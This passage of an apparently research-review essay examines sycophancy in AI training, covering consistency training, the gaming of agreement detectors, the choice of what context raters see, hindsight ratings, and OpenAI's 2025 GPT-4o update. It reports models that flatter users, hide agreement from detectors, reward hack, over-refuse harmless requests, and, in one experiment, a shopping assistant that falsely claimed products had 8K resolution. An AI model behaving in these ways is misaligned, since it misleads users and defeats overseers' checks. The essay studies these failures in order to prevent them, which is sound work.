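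But the method learns what is relevant from the raters. If they consistently reward agreement, then agreement helps predict their choices, and the training objective favors keeping it in the first part. The method is therefore better suited to removing accidental patterns than weaknesses the raters share. The reported gains also come from general tests, which don't measure how well the policies adapt to individual users.

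### Training a model to ignore cues

Consistency training teaches the policy directly to ignore a cue, without using a reward. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair an ordinary prompt with a version that adds a cue, such as "I like answer A". In one method, they record the model's response to the ordinary prompt and train it to give the same response when the cue is present. In another, they train the model's internal activations on the cued prompt to match those on the ordinary prompt.

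Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models less sycophantic without reducing accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The first method also cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety rules, from 67.8 to 2.9 percent on Gemini. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much.

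Consistency training assumes that the cue is irrelevant and that the model behaves well without it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested the first assumption in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* by training two small models with four versions of the method. On questions the models got wrong without a hint, hints towards the right answer lost about as much influence as hints towards a different wrong answer. In tests that use only wrong hints, as the original evaluations did, all of this lost influence would look like improvement.

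The researchers then tried training targets that depended on whether the hint was correct. This mostly weakened the whole effect, so the models resisted wrong hints less and still didn't follow right ones selectively. The hints were bare suggestions in multiple-choice questions, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Larger models that can reason might do better. Gupta, Zhang and Jin also cite work by Wang and colleagues, who rewarded correct answers while making the hints right half the time. Those models still performed well when the hint was right.

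The second assumption can fail too. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to misbehave, then applied seven methods that reward various kinds of consistency. The methods generally reduced reward hacking but made sycophantic models more sycophantic in most runs. A model that learns from its own responses can also reinforce its faults.

Right and wrong hints may lose influence together because models process them in similar ways. Ma, Zou and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both yielding to pressure and learning from evidence. Their attempts to separate the two by adjusting activations brought modest gains that depended on the model. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad report a correlation of 0.90 between sycophancy and willingness to accept other information, across open models and simple remedies.

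The link between sycophancy and self-correction isn't fixed, though. In *Room to Reconsider*, the two separated once models had enough room to reason, and self-correction became the larger effect.

### Can a policy game the detector?

Any penalty on agreement requires a way to detect it, and training may teach the policy to avoid detection. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia raise this problem themselves. A response can support a belief through what it includes or leaves out, without saying "you're right".

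Suppose that before training, 27 percent of responses openly endorse a false belief and another 3 percent endorse it in a veiled way that the detector misses. Both kinds earn 1 extra point, and the developer subtracts 1 point whenever the detector finds agreement.

| Optimization pressure β | Open agreement | Veiled agreement | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 27% | 3% | 30% |
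| 1 | 26% | 8% | 33% |
| 3 | 17% | 38% | 55% |

The detector would show agreement falling from 27 to 17 percent while actual agreement nearly doubled. The penalty was the right size, but the detector missed one in ten of the responses that should have received it.

Papadatos and Freedman's results are some evidence against the strongest form of this objection. They used GPT-4 rather than their probe to measure how much the comments on poems followed the user's opinion, so the improvement wasn't limited to what the probe could detect. But choosing the best of 32 responses applies much less optimization pressure than a long training run, and they acknowledge that probes can be brittle.

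The policy may also gain from agreeing in ways that agreement penalties were not designed to address. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models users who check surprising answers more carefully. Suppose an evaluator checks 80 percent of answers that contradict the user and 20 percent of those that agree. If 20 percent of both kinds are wrong, the evaluator catches errors in 16 percent of the contradicting answers and only 4 percent of the agreeing ones. The policy then benefits from agreeing even though nobody rewards agreement directly. In the paper's model, checking all answers equally removes the flattery but leads to exaggerated answers.

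A policy can game some detectors more easily than others. A detector of false beliefs reads the user's message, which the policy didn't write and so can't disguise, at least in the first turn of a conversation. A detector of agreement is easier to game because it reads the response, where the policy controls every word. Redaction has the same weakness, because a policy can learn to phrase an argument so that the redactor leaves it in. Withholding the user's opinion is harder to game, but it discards whatever the user knew.

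A developer who uses a penalty therefore needs a separate check on the responses the trained policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and testing each correction on more than one starting policy. These checks would probably have caught the overconfidence caused by their length penalty, but they can't rule out a habit nobody thought to measure.

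## How should a developer choose the degree of insulation?

The checks that expose a failed correction can also help a developer decide what evaluators should see. The decision depends on the channel and the task. For example, a user's job matters to a question about savings but not to one about the boiling point of water, so the developer has to test each channel on each kind of task.

### Measuring what a channel is worth

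A simple measure of a channel's worth is

value = (evaluator's accuracy with the channel) − (evaluator's accuracy without it)

Accuracy here means how often the evaluator picks the response that a better-informed reference prefers. For the savings question, the reference could be a financial adviser who reads the user's whole file and spends an hour on a case that a rater judges in three minutes. For a coding question, it could be a test of whether the program works. The reference must not share the weakness the developer is testing for. If the adviser also prefers responses that flatter the user, picking flattering responses will raise the evaluator's measured accuracy.

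The developer starts by having two matched groups of evaluators judge the same pairs of responses, one group with the channel and one without. The developer then trains one policy on each group's scores, saves copies of both policies during training, and repeats the measurement on responses written by each copy. A first pass that takes less work uses selection instead of training. The evaluator picks the best of 4, 16 or 64 responses, and the developer checks whether the picks get better or worse by the reference's standard as the number of candidates grows.

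The table gives an invented example. Evaluators who don't know the user's circumstances are right 70 percent of the time at every level of optimization. Evaluators who do know them start at 82 percent but fall to 66 percent after heavy optimization, because the policy has learned to mention the circumstances sympathetically without adapting its advice. The rows in between assume a steady decline.

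| Share of the planned optimization | Accuracy with context | Accuracy without context | Value of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 70% | +12 points |
| 25% | 78% | 70% | +8 points |
| 50% | 74% | 70% | +4 points |
| 75% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 100% | 66% | 70% | −4 points |

Showing evaluators the context is the better choice until three quarters of the way through training, when hiding it becomes better. A developer who plans to stop halfway should show the context, while one who plans the full run should hide it or look for a design in between. A single test before training favors showing it by 12 points in both cases, because the policy has not yet had any reason to exploit the context. The average over the whole run, +4 points, is also misleading because users get the policy from the end of the run, when the scores are least accurate.

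Evaluators' accuracy without the context can also fall during training. Evaluators who know nothing about the user may rely more on tone and length, which the policy can learn to exploit. If their accuracy dropped from 70 to 60 percent, showing the context would still be better at the end of the full run.

The late loss is harder to detect than the early gain. If each group judges different pairs, a standard statistical test needs about 200 judgments per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 12-point gain, and about 2,100 for the 4-point loss. These numbers are usually lower if both groups judge the same pairs, but a small pilot study could still easily detect the benefit of a channel and miss the harm.

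Two equally accurate evaluators can also produce very different policies. If one makes random mistakes and the other makes mistakes only when a response flatters the user, training will mostly average out the first evaluator's mistakes and teach the policy to exploit the second's. The developer should therefore count how often the evaluator preferred the more agreeable response in pairs where it disagreed with the reference. About half would suggest random mistakes, if the more and less agreeable responses are equally likely to be better, but 90 percent would suggest influence.

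Average accuracy can also hide which users the mistakes harm. Suppose personal circumstances change the right answer for one user in ten, and evaluators who don't see those circumstances get all of these cases wrong. Showing them the circumstances corrects these mistakes but, through flattery, adds mistakes in 12 percent of the other cases. Average accuracy falls by 0.8 points, but if a mistake does five times as much damage to the users whose circumstances matter, showing the circumstances is much better overall.

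### Designs between open and closed

A developer doesn't have to choose between showing evaluators everything and hiding a channel completely.

| Design | What it keeps | What it loses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced weight | Part of the channel's information | Some useful influence along with the harmful kind | Scores from evaluators with and without the channel |
| Blind score, then informed score | The channel's information and a record of its effect on each score | Strong evidence, if the developer limits revisions | A second reading of each response |
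| Separate scores for facts and fit | Context for judging fit, and protection for facts | Advice that is neither a plain fact nor a matter of style | More evaluators and a rule for combining their scores |
| Context from a third party | Facts that someone has checked | Anything the third party overlooks | Money, time and some privacy |
| Judgment after the consequences | Evidence of what the advice led to | Effects that appear too late to count | A long wait or a good simulation |

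One way to reduce a channel's weight is to show it to only some of the evaluators. Suppose raters who see the user's opinion choose a flattering response 80 percent of the time, while the others choose it half the time. If a quarter of the raters see the opinion, the flattering response gets 57.5 percent of the votes. Under the standard preference formula, its lead in reward score is then 0.30 points, down from 1.39 when every rater sees the opinion. A useful fact that swayed as many votes would lose as much influence. The benefit, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, is a weaker incentive to flatter.

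In a two-stage design, an evaluator scores the response without the context, then reads the context and revises the score. The developer can limit the revision to c points in either direction. Suppose an evaluator who knows only the sums scores the advice to invest at 7 out of 10 and the advice to keep cash at 6. After reading about the contract that ends in March, the evaluator would change the scores to 3 and 8 if there were no limit. With a limit of 2 points, the final scores are 5 and 8, so the safer advice wins. With a limit of half a point, both score 6.5.

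The context can reverse a blind ranking only if the two blind scores differ by less than 2c, and the same limit applies to flattery. A low limit therefore suits channels that should only settle close cases, while a channel needs a high limit if it can carry facts that make otherwise good advice dangerous.

The revisions also give early warning that the policy is learning to exploit the context. This is probably happening if evaluators increasingly raise their scores after reading the context but the reference shows no improvement in the responses. People have to give the blind score first because they can't forget what they have read, but they may then be reluctant to move far from that score. A developer who uses models as judges can avoid this by giving each stage to a separate copy.

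Separate scores for facts and for fit with the user work best when the facts don't depend on the user. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tests models on factual questions from invented users, assuming that a simple question generally has the same accurate answer for everyone. Rahman and Lybarger (2025) rewrite patients' health questions in different styles without changing the meaning. They score the answers for correctness and completeness, and separately for how well the language adapts to the person asking. A developer could hide the user's profile from the evaluator who checks facts and show it to the one who judges fit.

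The rule for combining the scores can change which response ranks higher. Suppose a warm response that says shares always recover within a year gets 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for fit, while a plainer, correct response gets 0.9 and 0.5. Adding the scores puts the false response ahead by 1.5 to 1.4. If fit counts only when accuracy is at least 0.8, the correct response ranks higher.

However, the best recommendation on whether to repay a loan or invest depends on the contract, so a blind fact-checker can't judge it and an evaluator who considers only tone will ignore it. The recommendation needs a third score, from someone who knows the user's circumstances. Splitting the evaluation also doesn't prevent a response from misleading the user with true but selective facts, unless the fact-checker looks for omissions.

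A third party can supply or check the context. An employer could confirm when a contract ends, or a separate model could extract the facts from the user's message and leave out the opinions. The check is most useful against errors that enter later in the conversation. For example, the policy may write "since your job is secure" when the user said the opposite, or ask leading questions until the user claims to be comfortable with risk. Neither error can affect a record made before the policy's first reply. In training with invented users, the developer can write such a record without exposing anyone's private data, but the users may be less varied than real ones.

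### Waiting for the consequences

An evaluator who rates advice immediately has to predict what will happen if the user follows it, and the advice can make that prediction too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting ratings after the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. The evaluator still reads the conversation, so this design adds information instead of removing it.

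In their main experiment, the policy was a shopping assistant that could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the customer had to ask about the features. The researchers gave each choice a "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, if the customer paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400, the score was 0.8.

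Liang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on immediate ratings, with Llama 3.1 70B playing the customers and judging the conversations. Customer satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained model claimed that two of the options had it, though none did. A model trained on ratings given after the outcome told the customer the truth.

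The researchers then tested two trained models on 200 people. Participants rated the assistant right after choosing. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone then rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the choice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
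| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings were nearly the same for both models, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to reject the one that misled people. For that model, immediate satisfaction did not correlate significantly with true utility.

These results are strong evidence that immediate ratings can be misleading, but weaker evidence for simulating the future. Buyers learned afterwards whether the product had a certain feature, but the assistant had known that all along, so showing the evaluator the product's specifications might have worked as well. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they couldn't use their second ratings to penalize an assistant that had talked them out of a good purchase.

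Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. As long as the simulator doesn't read the policy's response, the policy gains nothing by making the outcome sound better than it is. But the simulator's mistakes still affect the scores. If it always predicts that shares will recover within a year, advice that relies on such a recovery will score well. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture situations with many stages.

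Luck also makes financial advice hard to evaluate. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the user's contract is renewed. If it is renewed, investing leaves the user $500 better off than keeping cash. If it isn't, investing leaves the user $3,000 worse off. Investing therefore loses $900 on average compared with keeping cash. Yet an evaluator who sees one simulated outcome and picks whichever advice turned out better will choose investing 60 percent of the time, and a reward model fitted to those choices will favour it. The evaluator needs to see many outcomes at once, or record the size of each gain or loss.

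Even if hindsight is too slow or expensive for a whole training run, a developer can use it on a small sample and test other designs against that better-informed reference.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

The flattering GPT-4o update shows what can go wrong when a developer changes a channel's weight without such a reference. According to OpenAI, its pre-release tests generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

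Those signals included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the update had added to training. They could show that users liked the new model, but not whether they liked it for helping them or for agreeing with them. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the problem, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Liang and colleagues found a similar problem with immediate ratings.

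OpenAI also reported that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. To see how that can happen, suppose the main reward signal deducts 1 point for flattery and two new signals each add 0.6. With either new signal alone, flattery still loses 0.4 points, but with both it gains 0.2. A channel's value therefore depends on what else is in the reward, and the developer has to measure it again after combining the signals.

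The remedies that OpenAI announced did not include ending its use of the clicks. The company promised to test for sycophancy before release, to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when other results look good, and to offer some users an early version. These measures keep the information in the clicks, but they protect users only if the new tests catch influence that the clicks reward.

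### What developers' published policies allow

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) states that the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The model may acknowledge or ask about a user's opinion, but should not change its position "solely to agree with the user." The word "solely" allows the model to change its position when the user gives evidence.

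OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may adapt its tone and style to conversational cues, but should depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only when someone explicitly asks. For example, a model can answer a casual message casually, but should give a user who sounds confident about the stock market the same facts as anyone else. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 18, 2026 update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

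The Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants rather than the details of how it trains models, so it doesn't settle what evaluators should see. Its distinction between facts and style does suggest scoring the two separately and hiding the user's opinions from whoever checks the facts. The Spec is also a target that models don't fully meet. In tests OpenAI published in March 2026, its later GPT-5 models had overall compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s. OpenAI regards this as a real improvement on older models, though it expected some increase because the Spec had changed since it trained those older models.

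Anthropic relies more on judgment. Its *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and is the final authority on both. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses.

Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, because rules can fail in situations their authors didn't foresee. It sees the strongest case for rules where mistakes would do severe harm, where individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation." The last condition is also Milgrom and Roberts's reason for limiting managers' discretion. Anthropic wrote these conditions for Claude's decisions, but a developer could apply them to evaluators and use a fixed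 rule for a channel only where tests show that evaluators' judgment fails under pressure.

Anthropic explained when it announced Claude's constitution that Claude should generally put ethics, including honesty, ahead of helpfulness when they conflict. An evaluator who followed the same order would not excuse a false statement because the response pleased the user. This has much the same effect as counting fit only after a response passes the accuracy check.

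### Choosing for the savings question

For the user with $10,000 in savings and a $10,000 loan, the developer can test each channel with pairs of invented users who differ in one respect. To test the circumstances channel, the developer gives one user a contract that ends in March and the other a permanent job. The evaluator compares the same two responses for both users. If the reference prefers keeping cash for the contract worker and investing for the permanent employee, a blind evaluator is right exactly half the time because it can't tell the two users apart. An informed evaluator would still do better if its accuracy fell from 90 to 60 percent during training. Unless the policy's influence is extreme, the developer should show the contract to whoever judges the recommendation.

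The user's dislike of debt should matter mainly when the options are close. A two-stage score with a low limit on revisions works well here. The dislike can then tip the balance towards repayment, but it can't raise the score enough to favour a response that tells the user to empty the savings account.

A developer can test the influence of a user's opinion by comparing scores for two users, one who believes that markets won't fall and one who is unsure. The facts about shares are the same for both, so if the same response gets a higher factual score for the confident user, the difference is due to influence or noise. The developer should hide this opinion from the fact-checker. The evaluator who judges how well the response fits the user may still need it, because a good response should explain to the confident user why the belief is risky. That evaluator could reward agreement instead,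 so the developer should count the fit score only for responses that pass the factual check.

The argument about the loan is easy to verify, since 6 percent of $10,000 is $600 a year, so deleting it would do little to protect evaluators. A forecast of share prices is harder to check, and the evaluator should read it next to a response that argues the opposite. If the evaluator's accuracy still falls as training continues, the developer can remove the forecast before scoring and keep the arithmetic.

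### When to hide a channel, and when to leave it open

Complete insulation makes sense when a channel has almost no value for the task. If a developer has the answer key to a mathematics problem, the user's guess can't improve the score but might sway the evaluator. A user's medical history doesn't help human raters judge a grammar correction, and showing it to them exposes private facts. Removing a channel is also safer when it has only a small measured value, the developer plans a long training run, and there is no trustworthy reference for checking the later responses.

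A developer needs little insulation when evaluators can verify what they read, for example when a programmer pastes in an error message and the evaluator can run the code. The risk is also lower when the developer uses scores only to pick the best of a few responses. Scores that never affect training or the choice of model create no incentive, so a team that only monitors a released model can use all the context that privacy rules allow.

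Developers have the strongest reason to show evaluators a fact about the user when that fact would make ordinary advice dangerous. Evaluators who score weight-loss advice for a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia should know about the illness, even if the policy might learn to score somewhat higher by sounding sympathetic about it. The developer can limit this effect by giving no credit for sympathy unless the advice is safe for the user.
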